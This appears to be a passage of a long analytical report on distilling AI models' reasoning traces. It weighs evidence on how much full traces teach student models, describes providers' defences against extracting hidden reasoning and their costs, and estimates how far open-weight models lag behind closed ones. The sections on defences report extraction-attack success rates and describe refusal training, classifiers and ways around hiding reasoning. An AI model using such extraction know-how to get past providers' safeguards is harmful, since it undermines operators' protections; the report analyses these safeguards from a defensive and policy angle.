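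| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original traces | 74.9% |
| Rewritten traces | 13.6% |
| Answers only | 6.1% |

Alibaba's own published scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B on this test are above 60 per cent when the model writes out its working, so it could already solve most of these problems. Training on bare answers made it much worse, mainly because it learned to answer without reasoning and not because it lacked information about arithmetic. The gap of almost 69 points between the first student and the last therefore doesn't show that answers are nearly worthless without reasoning.

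Suppose a problem says that Sara buys seven boxes of 12 pens, gives away 15 pens and shares the rest equally among three children, and asks how many each child gets. A model that writes 84, then 69, then 23 does three easy calculations and can use each result in the next. A student trained only on answers learns to write "23" immediately. A language model does a fixed amount of computing for each token, so this student has to do all three calculations before it writes its first token, which small models are bad at.

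A competent developer would use the answers to check the student's own attempts, then reward the correct ones in RL or use them as training examples. That student would be a fairer comparison for the one that scored 74.9 per cent. If it scored 70 per cent, for instance, the teacher's traces would add about 5 points on this test, and most of the 69-point gap would come from using the answers badly.

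*Distilling the Essence* (2025) separates the reasoning from the answer in another way. Its students could read a whole training example, made up of a prompt, reasoning and an answer, but the researchers left some parts out of the loss. With the notation used earlier for SFT, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_j(\hat{u}_j)$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the student is trained to write the token at position $j$ and 0 if it only reads it. Setting $m_j$ to 0 for the prompt, the answer or both made little difference. Setting it to 0 for the reasoning made the student drastically worse.

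So nearly all of the benefit came from practice in writing the reasoning, rather than from having it available to read. This fits the idea that answer-only students fail because they learn the wrong habit. They could also fail because they lack information, since a student that never practises the teacher's reasoning may not learn its methods.

The student trained on the rewritten traces scored only 13.6 per cent, even though Ma and colleagues required these traces to keep the right answer and to read as coherent reasoning. Learning to write something before the answer therefore isn't enough, and the student evidently needs reasoning that it can use to reach the answer itself.

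That seems to conflict with the experiments Kambhampati cites, in which false traces taught students about as well as carefully chosen ones. A possible explanation is that a trace with false steps can still show a student how to break up a problem and keep working on it. Ma's group, by contrast, had a language model search for the rewriting instructions that did the most damage to test students, so their 13.6 per cent is a poor guide to the effect of providers' ordinary summaries, which leave a lot out but are meant to tell the reader what the model did.

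### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a problem takes five steps, with ten plausible choices at each, which makes 100,000 possible sequences. A student model given only the answer can check its result, but it can't see which choices lead there. With a full reasoning trace, it can learn the right choice at all five steps from one example.

Small improvements at each step also compound into a large improvement in the result. A student that gets each of the five steps right half the time will solve the problem about 3 per cent of the time, because $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$. If training on traces raises its success at each step to 80 per cent, it will solve the problem about 33 per cent of the time.

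The lessons in a trace are also easier to reuse than those in a final answer. The finished repair for a software bug may be two lines of code that are useful nowhere else. The reasoning behind it might show the model reproducing the fault, ruling out the obvious cause and checking which other parts of the program call the same function. A student can use those steps on the next bug. A summary may include the cause and the repair but leave out how the model ruled out the alternatives, so the student has to learn that part without an example.

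Results from training on maths answers may not carry over to agentic work. When a model fixes a bug through an API, the customer can usually see which files it opened, which commands it ran and what they returned. A student can learn much of the procedure from this record even if the reasoning between the actions is hidden. This may partly explain why Anthropic's student lost 8.6 points rather than 60 without the full traces, although it also had summaries.

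DeepSeek's requests to Claude suggest that developers value intermediate steps even when they can't get the original reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This gives a student model some steps to learn between the question and the answer, but they aren't Claude's actual trace and may leave out its mistakes and failed attempts.

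### Whether reinforcement learning closes the gap

The students in OpenAI's experiment improved a lot during RL. At the largest budget, the lead of the student trained on full traces grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench but shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro. The ratio between the two students' scores shrank on both tests. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on full traces scored nine times as high as the other before RL and a quarter higher afterwards.

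The summary-trained student rose from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent on SEC-bench Pro after a light round of RL, which was probably too little training to teach it that much about security from scratch. More likely, the student already had many of the necessary skills and RL taught it to use them, for instance by working for longer or by finishing a task in the form the test required. If so, much of the initial gap came from habits that a little RL can correct. The remaining gap of 8 to 10 points might come from methods that were in the full traces but missing from the summaries, or it might disappear with more RL.

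RL needs some successes to learn from, so it could preserve or widen the gap between the two students if full traces let one solve problems that the other can't solve at all. But if both sometimes succeed, RL can make both reliable, and the weaker one may catch up. Researchers don't agree on which case is more common. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points out that studies comparing RL with distillation disagree about which improves reasoning more, which makes it hard to say where the value of a frontier model's traces comes from.

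*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that RL closes the gap. Students trained on approximate traces gained as much after RL as students trained on the full hidden traces. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because an approximate trace contains more of the reasoning than a provider's summary does. The finding suggests that a student needs a reasonable version of the steps more than it needs the teacher's exact words.

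Even if RL eventually makes two students equal, the one that starts with better traces may get there with less computing. A student that solves a task 1.5 per cent of the time needs about 67 attempts, on average, for each success, while one that solves it 13.3 per cent of the time needs about eight. Those rates are the SEC-bench Pro scores before RL, and success varies a lot between tasks, but they show how a better start can make most of the attempts early in training unnecessary. Generating attempts takes more computing than any other part of RL, so full traces would help a Chinese developer short of chips more than the final difference in scores suggests.

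### How well the results apply to a competitor

Anthropic's student was a Claude model, so it presumably had much in common with Opus 4.8, including the tokenizer and perhaps some pretraining data. Opus's way of reasoning may therefore have suited it unusually well, and a model from Moonshot or Alibaba might gain less from the same traces. Olmo 3's developers found that traces from a capable teacher can even lower a student's scores when the student has already learned to reason from other models.

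The size of the student also matters, though it could have the opposite effect on the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than the models that leading open-weight developers release. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten traces did more damage to stronger students. They suggest that capable models are better at learning the patterns in a trace, including bad ones. If capable models also learn more from good traces, tests on small students will underestimate what a large developer would gain.

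Results in one field may not carry over to another. Interconnects calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". Full reasoning traces might help less in coding, where leading open-weight developers are already strong, and more in offensive security, if fewer of those developers have good training tasks for it.

Both companies also have an interest in the result, because it supports a policy they had already adopted and that their customers dislike. OpenAI did disclose that summaries gave better results at small budgets, which makes its account more credible. It also says it will keep testing with other students and training methods.

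The biggest problem is that the comparison is with a student trained on summaries, which represents a developer with no other source of reasoning. Leading open-weight developers also have traces from open-weight models, their own models' successful attempts and large RL systems. A gain of 8.6 points over summaries could shrink to 2 points over a good mixture of those sources, or stay at 8.6 if frontier traces contain methods that no open-weight model uses. Neither company's result shows which is closer to the truth.

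The experiment described earlier, which compares traces from closed models, traces from open-weight models and a student's own text, would address this if researchers extended it. They would need to add a fourth student, trained on the closed model's answers and summaries together with the best open-weight traces, because a well-equipped competitor can use these today. The students should be copies of a large model from outside the teacher's family. Researchers should continue RL until the scores stop rising and record how much computing each student needed. They should then test the students at several reasoning budgets, on new problems in both familiar and unfamiliar fields.

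Anthropic or OpenAI could run this experiment without a rival's help by downloading an open-weight model and training copies of it on their own traces. Academic researchers could run a cheaper version by treating a strong open-weight model as closed, summarising its traces and measuring how much worse a student does when trained on the summaries. If the fourth student, after RL, matched the one trained on the closed model's full traces, hiding the traces would be putting competitors at very little disadvantage. If it stayed 8 or 10 points behind however long the RL continued, the providers would have good evidence that their hidden reasoning is worth protecting.

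## Whether reasoning can be kept from competitors, and at what cost

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that new defences had made it much harder to extract their models' hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attacks that once succeeded about half the time now almost always fail. Anthropic estimates that distillers collect between a tenth and a hundredth as much of Claude's reasoning as before. Both companies evaluated their own defences, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all of its new defences. The changes have also forced some honest developers to rewrite working software.

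### The defences

Encryption hides a reasoning trace from the customer, but the model still has to read the trace during a long task, and the customer can ask the model to reveal it. Providers therefore use other defences alongside summaries and encryption.

One way to keep reasoning from competitors is to train the model to refuse requests for it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses attacks that once succeeded as training examples, and also trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, which can look like attacks. A pupil who asks why 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 wants to understand the method, and the model can write a new explanation without repeating its reasoning trace.

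OpenAI also uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. One checks customers' requests for extraction attempts, and another checks all the model's output for leaked reasoning, including what it passes to other software. Anthropic has a two-stage classifier for the same purpose. According to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, its performance is close to that of the filters that stop Claude from helping to develop biological weapons.

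Both companies also restrict where a customer can reuse encrypted reasoning. According to *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the text before the reasoning must be unchanged, and the model must be one that Anthropic allows to read it. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, can read reasoning from Claude Opus 5, but models older than Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.1's. For some models, the page also limits which accounts can reuse the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

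Finally, providers ban accounts. OpenAI looks for connections between accounts and closes whole groups at once, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands in all, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

Anthropic explained in February that well-organised distillers replace each account it closes with a new one, so bans alone can't stop them. But fast bans make distillation more laborious. The accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each. If Anthropic had closed every account after ten exchanges, the same 16 million exchanges would have taken 1.6 million accounts. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on applicants for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which distillers had abused most often.

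OpenAI also changed its usage policies, which since 20 November have explicitly banned attempts to extract protected reasoning. They also ban using its models to write training data, set tasks or grade answers for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Businesses now need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models, but not to build a model into their own apps. These rules won't deter someone who already uses fraudulent accounts, but they give OpenAI clearer grounds for acting against resellers.

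### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI had six AI models try to extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at its release in September, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November with updated ones. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see, and they changed their approach according to the target's replies. OpenAI reports their average success rates:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
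|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% |

When the success rate falls from 54 to 0.2 per cent, the number of attempts an attacker needs for each success rises from about two to about 500. For the current answer, it rises from about four to about 110. In July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts in two days. If each had been an attempt of the kind in this test, the original defences would have let through roughly 3,700 to 8,600 traces, and the updated ones 32 to 144. Each failed attempt also gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

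This is a large improvement, but an average can hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.2 per cent could mean that every method of attack fails 499 times in 500, or that nearly all methods always fail and one unusual method works every time. An attacker who found that method could keep using it until OpenAI noticed.

The attackers were also AI models in a company test, whereas a rival laboratory could assign a team of engineers to the problem for months. OpenAI trains its models on attacks that have already worked, so its defences may be best against methods it knows.

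O'Shei presents the result as a drop from one model to the next, but OpenAI changed the safeguards as well as the model. The test therefore can't show whether the drop came mostly from better refusals by GPT-6.2 Astra or from the new filters and limits on reuse. This matters to other providers, who could copy the filters more easily than the model. OpenAI has begun adding some of the improved defences to GPT-6 Astra, so it could separate the two effects by testing that model again.

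### What Anthropic estimated

In October, Anthropic estimated the reduction in actual traffic, saying "early evidence" suggested that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99 per cent less data. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company's more exact measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The reduction therefore applies to hidden reasoning, and distillers may still be collecting answers and summaries.

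A 99 per cent reduction in extracted reasoning would leave distillers with a tenth of what a 90 per cent reduction would. Suppose they had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens over some period. A 90 per cent reduction would leave them 10 billion, more than twice the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, so they could still build a substantial training set. A 99 per cent reduction would leave 1 billion, less than a quarter of R1's set, and building a substantial one would be much harder.

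Real traffic is better evidence than a simulated attack in one respect, because it includes the methods distillers actually use. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have learned to resemble ordinary customers, Anthropic would stop counting their traffic while they kept collecting reasoning. Anthropic may have allowed for this, but outsiders can't check.

Radar Digital adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long its results will last. That uncertainty is reasonable, since distillers have had little time to adapt to the newest restrictions.

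Neither company has measured how much these defences weaken a rival's model. Their experiments suggest that even perfect secrecy might lower a rival model's score by no more than the 8 to 10 points that separated summaries from full traces.

### Showing reasoning that teaches less

Antidistillation is an alternative to hiding reasoning traces. The provider shows customers the trace but changes it so that a model trained on it learns less. If this worked well, providers could let customers check a model's reasoning without giving competitors good training material.

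Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. Let $q(k)$ be the teacher's probability for token $k$, given the prompt and the text so far. The teacher then writes $k$ with this probability:

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log q(k)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(k)\right)$$

- $\log q(k)$ favours the tokens that the teacher would normally write.
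- $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls randomness. At a low temperature the teacher nearly always writes its most likely token, and at a high one it often writes others.
- $\hat{\Delta}(k)$ estimates how much training on $k$ would harm a student. It is positive if the student would get worse and negative if the student would improve.
- $\lambda$ sets how much that harm counts. At zero, the teacher writes as usual.
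- $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The difficult part is estimating the harm, because the provider doesn't have its rival's student model. Savani and colleagues use a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights, $p_\theta(k)$ its probability for token $k$, and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a set of test problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. Training the proxy on $k$ moves its weights in the direction $\nabla \log p_\theta(k)$, which makes $k$ more likely. For a small step, the effect on the loss is proportional to

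$$\left\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\, \nabla \log p_\theta(k) \right\rangle$$

This inner product is positive when the step that teaches the proxy to write $k$ also makes it worse at the test problems. Calculating it directly would be far too slow, because it would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary each time the teacher wrote a token.

The method avoids this by using the symmetry of the inner product. The same number also gives the rate at which $\log p_\theta(k)$ changes when the weights move in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$, which makes the proxy worse. For a small number $\epsilon$, a good approximation is therefore

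$$\hat{\Delta}(k) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(k) - \log p_\theta(k)}{\epsilon}$$

The provider calculates $g$ once and keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one with its weights moved slightly towards worse performance. For each new token, it runs both copies and compares their probabilities. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, that token becomes more likely in the trace.

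As a made-up example, suppose the teacher is about to start a sentence and gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Then" 0.4. At temperature 1, with a harm term $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ of −0.5 for "So" and +0.5 for "Then", the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher is now more likely to start with "Then", and the sentence reads just as well.

But the same adjustment can introduce mistakes. In the earlier example, the teacher gave the correct number, 147, a probability of 0.95 and the wrong number, 157, a probability of 0.03. If the harm term is −0.5 for 147, +0.5 for 157 and zero for everything else, the chance of writing 157 rises from 3 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. The provider can reduce $\lambda$ to prevent such errors, but the trace then hinders a student less.

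Savani and colleagues tested this trade-off on school and competition maths problems. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also produces poor training text. To make the student worse than it had been before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20 per cent. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still get 70 per cent right.

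The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which is encouraging for a provider that doesn't know who will copy its model. But 70 per cent is probably well below the teacher's normal score. DeepSeek reported 92.8 per cent for the same model on a set of competition problems, though with different test settings. Few paying customers would accept a loss of that size.

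A provider can avoid this loss by altering only the copy of the trace that customers see, after the model has finished its work. The trace rewriting that Ma and colleagues tested, described earlier, works this way.

PART, a 2025 method, makes gentler changes. A small model removes the teacher's self-talk, such as "wait, let me check", and reorders the intermediate conclusions. This is meant to keep the information a reader needs while disrupting the patterns a student would copy. On the 2024 AIME, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 54.2 per cent after training on the original traces and 46.9 per cent after training on the rewritten ones. The loss of about 7 points, or roughly two of the 30 problems, is similar to what Anthropic's student lost from training on summaries, though the tests and models differed. If that result held for frontier models, a provider could get much of the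 protection of a summary while showing customers far more of the reasoning.

TARS, from 2026, removes key sentences instead. This harms readers more obviously, because the sentences that teach a student most may also be the ones a customer needs. If the provider deleted the sentence in which the model corrects 157 to 147, the student would lose an example of how to fix a mistake, but an engineer would also no longer see evidence that the model had made one.

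Antidistillation also gives customers a new reason to distrust the reasoning they are shown, because a rewritten trace can look like the model's actual reasoning, while a summary is clearly incomplete. Someone investigating why an agent deleted a folder would need to know which steps the provider had moved, reworded or invented. A rewritten trace is therefore better suited to explaining an answer than to finding out what the model did.

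OpenAI disclosed in September that operators had got around the hiding of reasoning, and researchers have found ways around both hiding and antidistillation. A provider can reasonably expect either method to make copying slower and more expensive, but not to prevent it.

### Software that stops working

Limits on reusing reasoning cause problems for honest developers, who often edit a conversation's history. Suppose an agent reads a 50,000-token log file early in a task and finds the two lines that matter. If the whole file stays in the conversation, the model has to process it again at every later step, so a developer may cut it down to those two lines. Developers also replace old exchanges with summaries and change which tools the model can use partway through a task.

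Each of these edits changes the text before some of the model's reasoning. On affected accounts, Anthropic then returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rule covers accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. If a company opens such an account and runs a program written for an older model, the program may fail until someone rewrites it.

OpenAI's API drops the affected reasoning. The program keeps running, but the model may have to redo some of that reasoning, which takes more tokens and time and can make the answer worse. In the log-file example, if the model has written 30,000 tokens of reasoning since it read the file and has to repeat a third of them, the developer pays for 10,000 extra tokens. The developer has to weigh that against the cost of keeping the file, which is charged at every step and could be higher over a long task.

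Anthropic doesn't charge for old reasoning that its API drops when a customer changes model or account. The customer still pays for any new reasoning that replaces it.

OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without editing its earlier parts, and to use OpenAI's compaction feature when the conversation gets too long. Compaction keeps the later reasoning usable, but it also ties the customer more closely to OpenAI. Following this advice may take little effort for a new program, but it takes more for companies that already have their own software for trimming conversations and have tuned it to save money.

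### A 0.1 per cent error rate

Filters also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. At one million legitimate requests a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 wrongly blocked requests a day.

The share of blocked requests that are innocent depends on how common real attacks are. The table assumes one million requests in total, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a filter that catches 99 per cent of extraction attempts.

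| Extraction attempts per day | Attempts blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |

If attacks are rare, even a very accurate filter will mostly block people who have done nothing wrong. This is a reason not to ban an account after a single block. Anthropic applies stricter usage limits to accounts that keep trying, which is fairer because a customer blocked by chance is unlikely to be blocked repeatedly. But errors may not be random. A developer whose job is to investigate an agent's decisions could trigger the filter repeatedly by asking the agent to explain them.

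Agents also make a low error rate more noticeable. If an agent sends 200 requests during a task and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18 per cent. The agent may be able to rephrase its request and continue, but a program that doesn't expect a refusal could stop halfway through.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including those it blocks to prevent distillation, provided that the false-positive rate for that category is below 0.1 per cent. The charge makes repeated attacks more expensive. Honest customers whose requests are wrongly blocked also pay, but the sums are probably small. If a blocked request costs 10 cents on average, 1,000 wrongful blocks a day would cost Anthropic's customers a total of 100 dollars a day. An interrupted task could easily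 cost one company more than that. Refunding wrongful charges would remove the unfairness, but Anthropic would first have to work out which blocks were mistakes.

OpenAI's account of its defences doesn't include a false-positive rate, so its customers can't make the same calculation. A filter can make attacks very unlikely to succeed by blocking too much, so the drop in attack success from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent would be more impressive if OpenAI had shown that legitimate requests still got through.

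In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". By October, it had acknowledged that some developers had needed to change their software and that its filters sometimes blocked and charged the wrong people. These problems are probably minor for most customers. They are much more serious for developers who edit conversations heavily, run long tasks or move work between models.

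### Lost sales and weaker defences elsewhere

Distillers are paying customers, so a provider also loses money by turning them away. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens. In Anthropic's November price list, Claude Fable 5.2's premium fast mode costs 16 dollars per million input tokens and 80 dollars per million output tokens. At those prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between 16 million and 80 million dollars, though the distillers probably paid less, since ordinary access is cheaper. A large provider can afford to lose such sums, but a smaller one may be more tempted to keep the business.

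Anthropic acknowledges that this gives providers an incentive to do nothing. It also warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, and wants other developers, cloud platforms and companies that host models to adopt similar defences. OpenAI shares signs of attacks with other providers. It recommends that they record every successful attack and retest their models against these attacks whenever they update their safeguards.

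Such cooperation would make it harder for a distiller to find an unprotected closed model, but it wouldn't affect the supply of reasoning from open-weight models.

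## How far behind open-weight models are, and what withholding could add

If the new defences protect something valuable, open-weight models should fall further behind closed ones. Detecting this requires a reliable measure of the gap, but estimates for 2026 range from about two months to seven. Most of that variation arises because researchers chose different tests and counted the gap differently.

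### Months behind and points behind

Researchers usually state the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates it from the Intelligence Index, in which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis combines a model's results on several hard tests into one score. Take an open-weight model that came out on date $D$ with score $s$, and let $T$ be the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least $s$:

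$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. But the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The 3.4 months doesn't reflect Fable 5, which Anthropic released about a week before GLM-5.2 came out. Fable 5 widened the score gap but didn't change the date on which a closed model first reached 51. In June, nobody could measure how long open-weight developers would need to reach 60.

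The score gap can also shrink while the lag stays about the same. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later with a score of 57, which cut the gap to Fable 5 from nine points to three. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public. That count uses a different index from the same company, so it isn't strictly comparable with GLM-5.2's 103 days. Still, a three-month lag can mean a large or small score gap, depending on how much closed models improved during those months.

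For the same reason, a steady lag can hide a growing difference in ability. *On Kimi K3* guesses that the model was about six months behind, less than its predecessors were, but adds that "the months are denser now". The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months and that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long. If the doubling took three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

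### Epoch's and Raschka's estimates

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed since January 2023 by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

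Epoch's estimate of a four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better. It tests this by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating both models' scores. The open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but their uncertainty ranges overlap from about 151 to 159, so this rule may treat them as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

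According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on its index corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length when the index launched. At that rate, 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long, well above Mozilla's 1.74. The relationship may have changed since then, and it is too loose to show precisely what users of open-weight models are missing.

The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

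Raschka measures the lag on the day a model's weights become public:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

After an open-weight model's release, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American one. Epoch's averages include this growth between releases, unlike Raschka's release-day figures, so Epoch's should be somewhat longer even if both used the same tests.

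A closed provider may care more about how long its lead lasts, which can be much longer than an open-weight model's lag at release. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed its score on 4 November. Unless another open-weight model passed it sooner, Fable 5's lead lasted 148 days, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind that day.

### One model, several lags

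The choice of tests can change the answer even more than the method of counting, as the results for GLM-5.2 show. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers maths, science, software and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of the model's hacking skills. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of coding, web research and office work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

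| Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Time since that model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| SemiAnalysis, agentic work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
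| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

Some common tests are now too easy to separate strong models. On one set of competition maths problems in CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so even a large difference in mathematical ability could hardly show in the scores. An average that includes such tests makes the models look closer than they are on harder work.

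Developers can also train for a public test. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0, a gap of about 6 points. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs from one language into another, they scored 41.7 and 78.0, a gap of about 36 points. Epoch also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It says its own estimate may therefore be too low.

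Secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which is public, against GPT-5.5's 40.7. PortBench and ExploitBench both require long, difficult work, and open-weight models may be weaker at that. To separate the two causes, CAISI could write a private test that closely matched a public one in subject and difficulty, and see how much further GLM-5.2 fell behind on the private one.

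AISI's results support the idea that task length matters. One of its simulated attacks has 32 steps across a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track during a long task. It also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its 70 short tasks, because it has few simulated networks. The contrast is even larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, the smallest lag on record there, but did worse on AISI's long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

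Even estimates of the past gap depend on the tests used. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1's lag at 130 days, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On SemiAnalysis's tests, R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it updated R1 in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months.

### Whether open-weight models are catching up

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory makes an advance, such as long reasoning or reliable agents, and others work out how to reproduce it. They find that open-weight developers have caught up in about half the time of the previous cycle. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agentic period.

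That trend depends heavily on the starting model because it covers only three cycles. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open-weight developers took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the lag still fell from 8.5 months to six, but it did not halve.

Other estimates disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in 2026. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, though the earlier figure was an average over almost three years and the later one over five months. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert estimated a steady gap of about six months and expected six to nine months to remain normal. He warned that averages hide large weaknesses on individual tests. He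 changed his estimate after Kimi K3, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, before Kimi K3, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months.

Extending a trend line is risky when the trend is in doubt. Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index to get the date in the title *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

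Cloutier and colleagues also consider benchmarks an imperfect guide to real work. They accept that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, which would mean no lag, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work and credit the software around it.

All these comparisons also start from the day a closed model becomes available. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Closed laboratories' lead would be months longer if measured from the end of training, though open-weight developers also take time to release their models after training them. The release date matters more for distillation, which requires access to the model.

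### What losing distillation could cost in months

A rough calculation can turn a saving in computing into a lag. Suppose distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with $k$ times less computing. If the developer loses access to distillation, its computing goes only $1/k$ as far. Suppose also that the closed frontier's effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in method, grows by a factor of $g$ a year. The developer's model will then match an older closed model, from a time when the frontier's effective compute was $k$ times smaller. If that is $t$ months further back, then $g^{t/12} = k$, and so

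$$t = \frac{12 \ln k}{\ln g}$$

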